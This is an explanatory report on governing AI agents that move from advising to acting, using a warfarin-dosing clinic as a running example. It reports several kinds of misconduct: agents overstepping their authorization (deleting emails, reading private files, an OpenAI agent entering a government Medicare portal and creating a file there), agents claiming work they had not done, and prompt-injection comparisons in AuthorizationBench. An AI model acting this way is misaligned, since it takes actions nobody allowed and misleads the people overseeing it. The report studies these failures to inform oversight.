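# Agentic and Multimodal AI in Decision Support: Governance as Systems Move from Advice to Action

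## What changes when an AI system moves from advising to acting?

Decision support is software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision and carries it out. Examples include a hospital program that warns a doctor when two drugs interact badly and a credit score on a loan officer's screen. A person who notices bad advice can reject it before it causes harm. Newer AI systems can act on the decision themselves by sending the prescription, releasing the loan or changing the record. Governance here means the checks, permissions, laws and lines of responsibility around such a system. Many of those now in force date from when the software only gave advice.

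The newer systems are usually called agents. An agentic system pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools (other software it can call, such as a search engine, a patient database or a payment system) and adjusting to what it finds. This is a working definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that computer scientists have used the word in disparate ways since the 1970s, and that the leading companies still differ. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user. Anthropic defines them by who runs the process, as systems in which the language model directs its own steps and use of tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, applies a simpler test, which counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. That includes both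 a program that looks up one file and one that works unattended for hours.

The vagueness causes problems for users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. That worry hardly arises with decision support, because asking a question does not commit anyone to anything.

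A multimodal system takes in more than one kind of input, such as text, images, sound, sensor readings or screens. A system can be multimodal without being agentic, such as one that reads a scan and a case history but only drafts a report, and an agent that handles only text can still move money. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical AI, treats the two as capabilities that increasingly occur together. Where they do, the review argues, evaluation should cover the whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and people, because judging one model by its one output no longer makes sense.

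With a human in the loop, in the strict sense, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. Many writers use "in the loop" more loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply it to any design that builds in human oversight, intervention and collaboration, which would cover both arrangements. The strict sense is worth keeping because, when the person is away, a system that needs approval has to wait, while one that is only monitored goes ahead.

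### The four stages of automation

Long before language models, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) asked which parts of a job to hand over. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an influential scale of ten levels of automation, from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out.

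Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A machine may make a diagnosis by itself and leave the treatment entirely to a doctor. In other cases, a doctor makes the diagnosis and software chooses and delivers the drug. Each system therefore has four levels of automation, one for each stage, and two products with the same overall label may leave quite different work to the person. Parasuraman and his co-authors also stressed that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A doctor who used to choose doses and now reviews them has a different job, and may need different information to do it well.

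### A blood-thinner dose, stage by stage

Suppose a hospital clinic manages warfarin, a blood thinner, for a 72-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in his heart. Too little warfarin leaves him at risk of a stroke, and too much could cause a serious bleed. The right dose varies from person to person, so the clinic tests his blood regularly. The test measures his INR, which rises as his blood takes longer to clot and should stay between 2 and 3. He is supposed to take 5 mg every evening from a weekly pill box. On Thursday morning his INR is 1.5, and he sends the clinic a photo of the pill box with the tablets for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday still in it.

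A doctor who studied the photo would conclude that he had missed three doses, leave the prescription alone and ask him what had happened. Suppose the clinic has an AI system that reads the blood test, the record and the photo, and glare on the plastic lid causes it to register the three compartments as empty. The consequences of that mistake depend on how many stages the clinic has automated.

If the system only displays what it has gathered, the doctor sees an INR of 1.5, a dose of 5 mg and the words "all doses taken". The words are wrong, but the patient is no worse off so far. The doctor can catch the error by opening the photo or phoning the patient before she next decides on the dose, which may give her the rest of the day. Her main difficulty is that she cannot check what the screen leaves out. If it shows the words without the photo, she has little reason to doubt them.

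Once the system also interprets the information, the screen shows the conclusion that the patient's current dose is probably too low, because his INR is below range even though he takes his tablets. The inference is sensible, but it relies on the misread photo. The doctor has as much time as before and the same means of stopping the error, but she now has to check what the conclusion is based on to find it.

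A system that also recommends would propose 6 mg every evening and another test in two weeks. The error is hard to catch because this would be a reasonable step for a patient who really had taken every tablet. The doctor now only has to judge whether 6 mg is a sensible dose, rather than work out why the INR is low. The recommendation can't harm anyone unless she places the order, and a pharmacist and the patient could still catch the error after that. But she may spend only a few seconds on it between appointments. Experiments also find that people are most likely to do badly when automation fails around this step, where the system moves from analysing to choosing.

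When the system sends the order itself, an error no longer needs a person to act on it and will reach the patient unless somebody stops it. The doctor can stop it only if a notice arrives and she reads it in time. A pharmacist may query the change, but won't see it if the order is a text message asking the patient to add a 1 mg tablet he already has at home. The patient may well remember the missed tablets, but he cannot know that the new dose assumes he took them. They all have only hours to catch the error before he takes that evening's tablet.

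After that, a warfarin mistake is fairly easy to correct. The drug's effect builds over several days, and a clinic that learns of the mistake can withhold a dose or, if necessary, give vitamin K, which counteracts the drug. But someone has to notice the mistake, and the next blood test is two weeks away. By then his INR may have been above 3 for days. With a fast-acting drug given through an infusion pump, there might be only minutes to correct a mistake.

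*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at the oil company ExxonMobil, puts the break in the same place. At the decision-support level of its five-level scale, an agent's errors can degrade a human decision, but people still carry out every action. One level up, "failures become actions rather than advice".

Governing the system takes more work with each step. When the system displays or interprets information, the clinic mostly needs to know whether the output is accurate, which it can check by comparing a sample of outputs with the photos and records. When the system makes recommendations, the clinic also needs to know whether the doctor accepts good ones and rejects bad ones. Testing the software alone cannot show this, because it also depends on the doctor.

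Once the system places an order, three more questions arise. Had the clinic authorized it to change this patient's dose, and by how much? Can anyone undo the order, and until when? Who is responsible if the doctor never saw the order, the vendor never met the patient, and the clinic's managers only switched the feature on? The earlier questions still apply, and answering one does not settle the others. Suppose the man is due for surgery and his surgeon has asked the clinic not to change any of his drugs until then. A change to 6 mg could be pharmacologically correct even though the system was not authorized to order it.

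### Five roles for the user

The four stages describe the work, but another way to describe the shift is by what the person still has to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the best-known recent scheme of this kind. It defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, and it distinguishes five levels by the user's role. The right-hand column below applies each role to the warfarin clinic.

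| User's role | How the work divides | In the warfarin clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | The doctor asks for a summary of recent INRs, then chooses and orders the dose |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | The system drafts a plan; the doctor rewrites half of it and phones the patient herself |
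| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences | The system plans the change and asks the doctor what might explain the low INR |
| Approver | The agent does the work and turns to the user for sign-off, or when it gets stuck | The system prepares the order for 6 mg and waits for a click |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off | The system sends the order; the doctor can read about it afterwards |

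To show that these are choices, Feng and colleagues vary the user's role while keeping an example agent's model, tools and request the same. The agent can navigate a screen, browse the web, run code and write documents, and it is asked to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports that the user has found. When the user is an observer, it returns a finished report with code analysis and figures.

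The difference between a consultant and an approver is easy to underestimate. In the essay's example, an agent that consults the user may ask what the final report should be like, while an agent that seeks approval has already chosen a bullet-pointed document and asks for a yes or no. In the clinic, if the system asks a doctor what might explain the low INR, she could well mention missed tablets. If it gives her a finished order to approve, nothing prompts her to think of them. She takes part in both cases, but only in the first is she in a position to add something the system lacked. The version of the essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website lists, as an open problem, how to keep approval from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping".

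The observer is the role closest to a human on the loop, but it is only an approximate match. In the original essay, the observer cannot give input or change the agent's course, and can only use an emergency switch that stops everything. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five roles for regulated settings and describes an observer who "monitors and can intervene". With only the emergency switch, a doctor who wanted to protect one patient would have to stop dosing for every patient on the system, instead of intervening to cancel that patient's order.

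### Is autonomy really a separate choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that an AI agent does not automatically become more autonomous as its model improves. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone on a narrow, simple task. On this view, the clinic could buy the most powerful system on the market and use it only to display blood tests. Some companies have begun to base rules on a related distinction between what a system can do and what it is permitted to do.

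There is some evidence that people do not always use AI systems as autonomously as the models allow. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile stretch of work nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas one would expect a jump at each new release if better models alone had driven it. Anthropic concluded that the models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The measure is rough, as the company concedes. The mix of users was changing, a faster model finishes sooner, and the longest stretches had shortened somewhat by mid-February. Still, the results are consistent with the view that users and product designers decide how much autonomy a given model has, and can change it.

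The separation is harder to maintain in testing. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes an "assisted evaluation." Testers first run an agent on a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, they place it at the observer level. If it falls short, they add help by degrees (first approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on) until it reaches that rate, and the help it needed determines its level. But an agent may fall short because its developers built it to stop and ask, or because it is bad at the task and never asks. A clinic would want the first agent and should be frightened of the second. Both have low success rates, so testers can't distinguish them by score alone, but they might be able to with the logs of user involvement that the essay also calls for.

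### Autonomy and agency

A scale of user roles leaves out what the system can do to the world. Feng and colleagues call this agency, and treat it as a second property that can be adjusted alongside autonomy. They define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but works through sums all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, whereas one that has many tools but checks with its user at every turn has high agency and low autonomy.

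Safin and Balta rate agency on a separate scale, which also has five levels. At the lowest level, a model only reasons over the text it receives. At the second, an agent can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields. At the third, it can read outside sources but not alter them. Agents at the top two levels can write to outside systems. The fourth level covers drafts and pending records, which are easy to undo, while the fifth covers final submissions, payments and changes to an authoritative record, which are harder to undo.

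Using two scales lets the warfarin clinic distinguish options that one scale would blur. It could let a system run all night, reading every new INR and listing the patients who are out of range, with no power to change anything. It could also have a system that writes straight to the prescribing record but acts only when a doctor tells it to. Safin and Balta regard both designs as workable under strict rules, but they are much more wary of a system that writes to the record without anyone signing off. They argue that the two dimensions are separate but coupled, because the more autonomously a system runs, the fewer chances people have to correct it, and so the less it should be able to do. That seems right as a rule of thumb, and it does not contradict Feng and colleagues, since two dimensions can be set independently even if some combinations are unacceptable. The claim rests on argument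 and two worked examples from the public sector, and Safin and Balta acknowledge that the curves they draw to show the trade-off are a sketch.

### What a single scale hides

Reversibility is the most obvious omission from any ladder of autonomy. As Safin and Balta argue, whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. A doctor's signature on the order for 6 mg doesn't make the dose any easier to reverse. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's change to a software repository, which is easy to roll back, with a command to an industrial chemical process, which may not be. The agents taking these two actions could be on the same rung of the ladder.

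Anthropic researchers had Claude score nearly a million individual tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10, and the two scores sometimes diverged widely. Sending out meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Only 0.8% of all the actions looked irreversible, which is somewhat reassuring. But about half the calls came from software engineering, where actions are often easy to undo, so the figure is weak evidence of how often actions in hospitals are irreversible.

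Speed is also missing, and it affects reversibility. A warfarin order is easy to withdraw while it is pending, harder once the pharmacy has filled it, and impossible once the patient has swallowed the tablet, so whether an order is reversible depends on how fast the later steps happen. If a clinic speeds up its pharmacy without changing the AI system, the system's mistakes become harder to undo even though its level of autonomy stays the same.

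A fault in a system that acts can also affect many people before anyone notices it. Suppose the clinic tests each of its 3,000 patients about once a month, which comes to some 150 results every working day, and every patient sends a photo. If a software update makes the system misread 2% of the photos in a way that leads to a wrong order, it will issue three wrong orders a day. If the first sign of trouble is a patient with a bleed two weeks later, about thirty people will have had a wrong order by then. A single doctor who misjudged pill boxes at the same rate would see only a fraction of those patients, and her colleagues would not all start making the same mistake at once. Labelling the user an "observer" doesn't show this difference in scale, because the label can apply whether the system doses one patient or 3,000.

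Some official guidance already uses more than one scale to assess AI systems. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), summarising Singapore's framework for agentic AI, lists the factors that an organisation should weigh before deploying a system. The list separates the system's level of autonomy from the scope and reversibility of its actions, its access to sensitive data, the complexity of the task and how much error the field can tolerate, but it does not include speed.

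## What can go wrong when a system carries out a task in many steps?

To change a warfarin dose from start to finish, a system has to find the latest INR, look up the current dose, check for new drugs that interact with warfarin, read the photo of the pill box, choose a dose, send the order, write a note in the record and book the next blood test. An error at any step can spoil the result. A long task also creates problems that a single recommendation does not have. The system can lose an instruction, do things that nobody asked for, or continue when it should have stopped to ask.

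### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. Its chance of completing a task of *n* steps without an error is then 0.99ⁿ, or about 82% for 20 steps and 61% for 50. A clinic might accept a program that gets 1% of its lookups wrong, but it would be unlikely to accept one that makes errors in about 40% of its 50-step tasks.

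The figures improve a lot if the system, or a person watching it, catches errors before they matter. If these checks catch a share *r* of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − *r*).

| Errors caught and corrected | Error-free result over 20 steps | Error-free result over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 61% |
| Half | 90% | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 95% |

By this arithmetic, a mediocre system with good checks can outperform a better one without them, provided the checks run before an error takes effect. However, many medical agents may have little ability to recover from errors. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review of such systems, found that error recovery was sparse.

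Errors at different steps are usually not independent. Some tasks are harder than others, and a system tends to fail repeatedly on the hard ones. In an extreme case, it might fail at every step in 1% of tasks and at none in the other 99%. It would still get 99% of steps right, but it would complete 99% of its 50-step tasks instead of the 61% expected if errors were independent. Such clustering makes the overall success rate higher than the simple formula gives. But it also makes a second attempt, or a second opinion from the same model, less useful, because it will probably fail on the same tasks.

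An early error can also cause later ones. If the clinic's system misreads the photo, it will choose a dose, write a note and book a test on the mistaken assumption that the patient took his tablets, though it may carry out each of those steps correctly in every other respect. These knock-on errors don't change the chance of an error-free result, because the misreading has already ruled that out, but they make the damage larger and harder to spot. By the end, the order, note and appointment in the record all agree, so a doctor who compares them will find nothing odd.

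*Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and concluded that multi-step work, outside tools and stored memory "may amplify" the spread of errors. The cautious wording is fair, since only 12 of the sources dealt with agents in the strict sense.

### Agents in simulated medical records

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested agents on 100 tasks in a working copy of a hospital record system, loaded with altered records of real patients. The tasks were adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. An agent had to find the relevant data, reach a judgment, place orders and write up its plan. This took 27 tool calls on average. An earlier benchmark, MedAgentBench, mostly tested single actions, such as retrieving one lab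 value.

Each task has about seven checkpoints, and an agent must pass all of them to complete the task. For orders, a program checks the record afterwards for the correct order, so an agent gets no credit for intending to place it. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 32%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%. If failures were independent, an agent that passed about 89% of checkpoints would complete 46% of tasks, so an agent can do well at each stage and still fail more than half the tasks.

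The failures were concentrated in certain tasks, however. Liu and colleagues ran every task three times. If GPT-5.5 had had the same 46% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded all three times on about 10% of tasks and at least once on about 85%. It actually succeeded all three times on 28% and at least once on 57%. It failed every time on about 43%, and on the rest the result varied from run to run. Those varying results are awkward for a hospital, because a successful trial run is little evidence that the system will succeed with the next patient.

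About half the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, but the two leading models seldom reached a wrong conclusion. More often they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Failures in the written notes came mostly from errors earlier in the task. When these models failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the correct order in the note but never placed it. A colleague who read the note would assume the test had been ordered.

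Extra steps can also lower the risk of error if the agent uses them for checking. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task, against 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues think its deeper search of the record helped it get the facts right. But more calls don't guarantee success, since Kimi-K2.6 made just as many as GPT-5.5 and completed only 17% of tasks.

The scores are already dated, because all 12 models came out by the spring of 2026 and companies have since released better ones. An agent also fails the whole task if it omits one required item, so a 46% success rate does not mean that the other 54% of patients would come to harm. The agents could not consult a doctor partway through, as they might in a real clinic.

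### Instructions that drop out

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. During a task, the window holds the user's request, whatever the agent has read and a record of its steps so far. When a long task fills the window, the software around the model may cut or summarise the older text.

Suppose a message from the surgeon reaches the clinic's system first thing in the morning, asking for the man's drugs to be left unchanged until his operation. The system then works through 150 blood tests. If the summary keeps the results but leaves out the message, the system will reach his INR of 1.5 with no sign that anything is missing. The message is still in the inbox, but nothing prompts the system to read it again.

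An instruction can also last too long. If the system stores "no drug changes" in its memory and nobody removes the entry after the operation, the system may leave a dangerous dose unchanged. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists both faults among 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent to do something its user did not authorize.

### Doing more than the user asked

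Zhang and colleagues begin with an invented example. Emily asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails were only promotions, so she has lost nothing important, but the agent acted when she wanted decision support.

This kind of overreach is easy for two reasons. First, an agent working towards a goal comes across other jobs, and a short request rarely specifies where it should stop. If the clinic's system finds that the patient also takes aspirin, which raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, it may treat stopping the aspirin as part of managing his warfarin safely, even though his cardiologist may have prescribed the aspirin for a good reason. Second, an agent's permissions are often broader than its task. The clinic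 has to let the system write to the prescribing record so that it can change warfarin doses, and the same access may let it stop the aspirin.

In conventional software, an administrator can specify exactly what each user may do, but an agent gets much of its authority from instructions in ordinary language and has to infer the limits. To measure how well agents do this, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 real cases of overreach from social media, news reports, legal documents and research papers, and turned each into a task that an agent could perform in a simulated environment. They made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks in ten fields, including healthcare and finance.

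Every task in the simulated environment specifies an instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions that the user has not authorized. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account, which the user did not authorize. The environment is deliberately designed so that such actions are possible but never needed to finish the task.

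Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before acting), each in three harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. They tested all 24 combinations, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another AI model judged each run. A human checked 100 of the runs and agreed with that model's verdict on authorization in 97.

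Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's harness. Agents that completed more tasks were not reliably better at staying within their authorization, as the configurations that completed between 93% and 97% of tasks included those with both the lowest and the highest rates of unauthorized action. An agent could also exceed its authorization and still fail its task. Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked to find a sales target in its own workspace, but it searched outside that workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

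Raising the reasoning effort from low to high barely changed the overall rate, which went from 19.3% to 19.1%, but individual models moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. A clinic that raised the reasoning effort as a safety measure would have to check whether its own system got better or worse.

Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of pressure in 87 matched pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task had a malicious instruction planted in the agent's material (prompt injection), and the other had an ordinary pressure, such as an approved procedure that takes longer than an unauthorized shortcut. Surprisingly, agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than with the malicious instruction (17.6%). One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that developers train models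 to resist suspicious-looking planted commands, whereas a convenient shortcut looks like good work. The result means that a hospital can't rely on security against attackers to keep an agent within its instructions.

In another 91 pairs, overreach rates were similar whether or not the unauthorized action would directly cause harm. They were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a gap that could be due to chance. Tests that check only for harmful outcomes would miss the harmless cases, which made up more than a third of all the overreach. In the clinic, such tests would pass a system that stopped the man's aspirin without permission, as long as he came to no harm.

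### How often does this happen in ordinary use?

Zhang and colleagues built their test tasks from cases in which agents had already exceeded their authorization, and put the agent under some pressure in every task. Their data therefore do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what was authorized. The everyday rate could be far lower.

The rate of overstepping could also be higher for some kinds of work. The judge checked only for unauthorized actions listed in advance, so it would have missed any others. Each run was also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, which leaves little time for an agent to lose track of an instruction or for a task to expand. The benchmark is better suited to comparing agents than to predicting how often one will overstep in a particular clinic.

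Overreach clusters in particular tasks, as failures did in the medical records. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24% of the combinations of agent and task. If every run had carried the same independent 19% risk, the figure would have been about 47%. Testers therefore have a reasonable chance of finding the tasks where agents overstep if they try each one several times.

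A second study starts from complaints. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts that appeared in eight Reddit communities, many of them devoted to coding, between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected, and sorted them into 23 categories. The largest was running on without making progress, with 1,017 reports. The categories closest to AuthorizationBench were smaller:

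| Failure | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Doing work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

In one unverified account, a user wanted an agent only to advise on a piece of writing, but it started rewriting sections. This is the same problem as in the inbox example, but reported by a real user.

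These counts don't measure how often agents fail either. The percentages are shares of reported failures, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. People are also more likely to post about something dramatic or infuriating. Users reported agents failing to ask more than three times as often as agents asking too much, but they may not bother to complain about unnecessary questions. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, unnecessary questions ranked among the least serious failures. Across all 23 categories, the number of Reddit reports had essentially no correlation with the share of surveyed users who had experienced the failure.

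The survey also showed that the failures people considered most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, which is a problem for recovery. They included bypassing a security control, acting without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done. The last accounted for 679 of the Reddit reports. In one case, an agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, and the user learned only later that it had left one unchanged. A person who relies on the agent's summary cannot correct an error like that.

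Another 863 reports described agents violating an explicit instruction. In some of these cases, the agent may have lost the instruction during a long task, but a user can rarely tell whether that happened or the agent still had the instruction and did not follow it.

### Does it help if the agent asks?

In AuthorizationBench, agents could send the user a question at any time. In about a third of runs, they asked one before finishing. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field, and it was in the same direction for all four models.

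This association may overstate or understate the effect of asking, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask. They may have asked mainly in tasks where the limit was easy to see and they would have respected it anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would need to make agents ask in a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare the results.

Agents can also ask whether to continue too late for the question to be much use, such as when the emails are already gone. In 68% of the runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorized action.

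The user was also simulated. It had exact information about which actions were out of bounds, answered whenever the agent wrote, and had instructions to refuse any unauthorized proposal. Under those conditions, asking would probably help somewhat, because the user would normally refuse if the agent proposed to overstep. A busy doctor, by contrast, might approve a request without reading it, or not answer for hours.

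### The Australian Medicare portal

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to Australia's parliament, OpenAI gave an internal agent the harmless task of researching medical spending. The agent lacked some of the safeguards on the company's public models. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

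OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

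The word "hacking" is open to dispute. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the site directed visitors to an entry point that needed no login, so the agent may have gone where the site sent it. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Three days later, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorized to.

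The quality of the site's security matters more for deciding how much blame its owner shares than for deciding whether the agent overstepped. Weak security does not give an agent permission to enter, and creating a file on a government server is hard to justify as research into medical spending. The agent had a legitimate goal, met an obstacle and looked for another route, much as agents did under ordinary pressure in AuthorizationBench.

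Nobody was in a position to stop the incident, which OpenAI's security team had documented by 12 August after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. The company waited until 10 September to notify the agency that runs Medicare. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI has since apologized and promised money for Australia's cyber defences. The government has set up a taskforce, and the incident has strengthened its case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027.

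## What changes when a system also reads images, sound and screens?

The wrong order at the warfarin clinic began with a misread photo of a pill box. Images, recordings and screens carry information that a written record lacks, but they introduce errors that text-only tests cannot detect.

### How a model combines different inputs

A language model works on numbers, so it first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. During training, items that play similar roles end up with similar embeddings. To handle photos, developers usually add an image encoder, a second network that cuts a picture into small squares and produces an embedding for each. A connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. In the clinic, the model then processes a single sequence that combines items from the photo, the blood test and the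 doctor's notes. It can also take in a recording as short slices of sound, and a screen as a screenshot, which it handles like any other image.

Because all the inputs are in one shared form, the model can use one to interpret another. An INR of 1.5 has many possible explanations, and a photo of untouched tablets makes missed doses a more likely one. If glare makes the photo hard to read, the low INR is also a reason to suspect that the tablets are still there.

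Experiments show that models can make fewer mistakes when they combine inputs. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on 40 computer-generated photographs of people with a visible sign of disease, such as the crusted spots of chickenpox. Adding a chest X-ray that pointed to the same disease reduced the share of photographs in which the model missed an important finding from 27.5% to 12.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, from 10% to 2.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 7.5% to 2.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. Comparing inputs can also expose mistakes in a record. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a model that received evidence from the X-ray alongside the written report flagged 97.7% of 262 inconsistent items and wrongly flagged 0.6% of 262 consistent ones.

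A good combined score can mislead, though. *CheXFuse* (2026) describes a model that classifies chest X-rays as normal or abnormal from the image and accompanying text. In 38 test cases, an image-only version and a text-only version persistently gave opposite answers. The combined model matched the text-only version every time and was right in 37 cases, so these cases are no evidence that the image helped. Baydili and colleagues argue that a multimodal system should have to beat the best single test, and a hospital could use this kind of comparison to check whether it does.

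### Answers that do not depend on the image

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image if the question gives enough away. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training allows this. Training reduces a penalty, *L*, for poor predictions. The best model that ignores images has a higher penalty than the best model overall, and the difference is

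*L*(ignores images) − *L*(best) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

The right-hand side is the information the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. If nearly every training question that mentions a fracture comes with an image of one, that quantity is small, and a model loses little by answering yes whatever the image shows.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems use the image by changing it and keeping the question the same. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight freely downloadable systems, five of which take in both images and text. When a question asked whether a finding was present, they also tried it with another patient's X-ray for which the right answer was the opposite. One of the five, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to everything. Another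 changed its answers about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it flipped. The other three responded to the image, but each kept about half of its originally correct answers after the swap made them wrong. A language model that received no images scored 55.3% on the full set, higher than two of the five. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

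The leading commercial models share the weakness to some extent. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used editing software to replace the polyp, tumour or other lesion in 219 images with ordinary-looking tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. Nine models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, were right on 83% to 89% of the images that still had their lesion, but they reported a lesion in 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased.

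Perhaps poor editing left traces of the lesions. Two specialists reviewed 36 of the edited images, unlabelled and mixed with other images, and judged only 20 to be free of the lesion. The models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on those 20, compared with 65% on the other 16. Traces therefore seem to explain only part of the result, although 20 images is a small sample. Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. However, it did no better than its untrained version on unedited colonoscopy frames, and it recognised fewer real lesions than Gemini 4 Argon on new images from other sources (48% against 74%).

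Models do sometimes use images. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), accuracy fell by roughly 25% for all five models when researchers blanked the images. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 beat an approximate human score on some specialist exam questions with images, although models generally got more from a question's text than from its picture. A clinic that wants to know whether its own system uses the pill-box photo has to change the photo and see whether the answer changes.

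### Missing and unreadable images

If the patient's message arrives but the photo fails to upload, the system should ask for the photo again. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 200 questions that referred to an image but came without one. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average, a behavior the paper calls a mirage.

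When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from medical images that had not been provided, its invented answers were skewed towards illness, with heart attacks and melanoma among the most common. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem, because four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six standard benchmarks after the researchers removed the images. An agent can also lose a file between two steps of a longer task, and the next step would then receive a fluent description with no sign that the file was missing.

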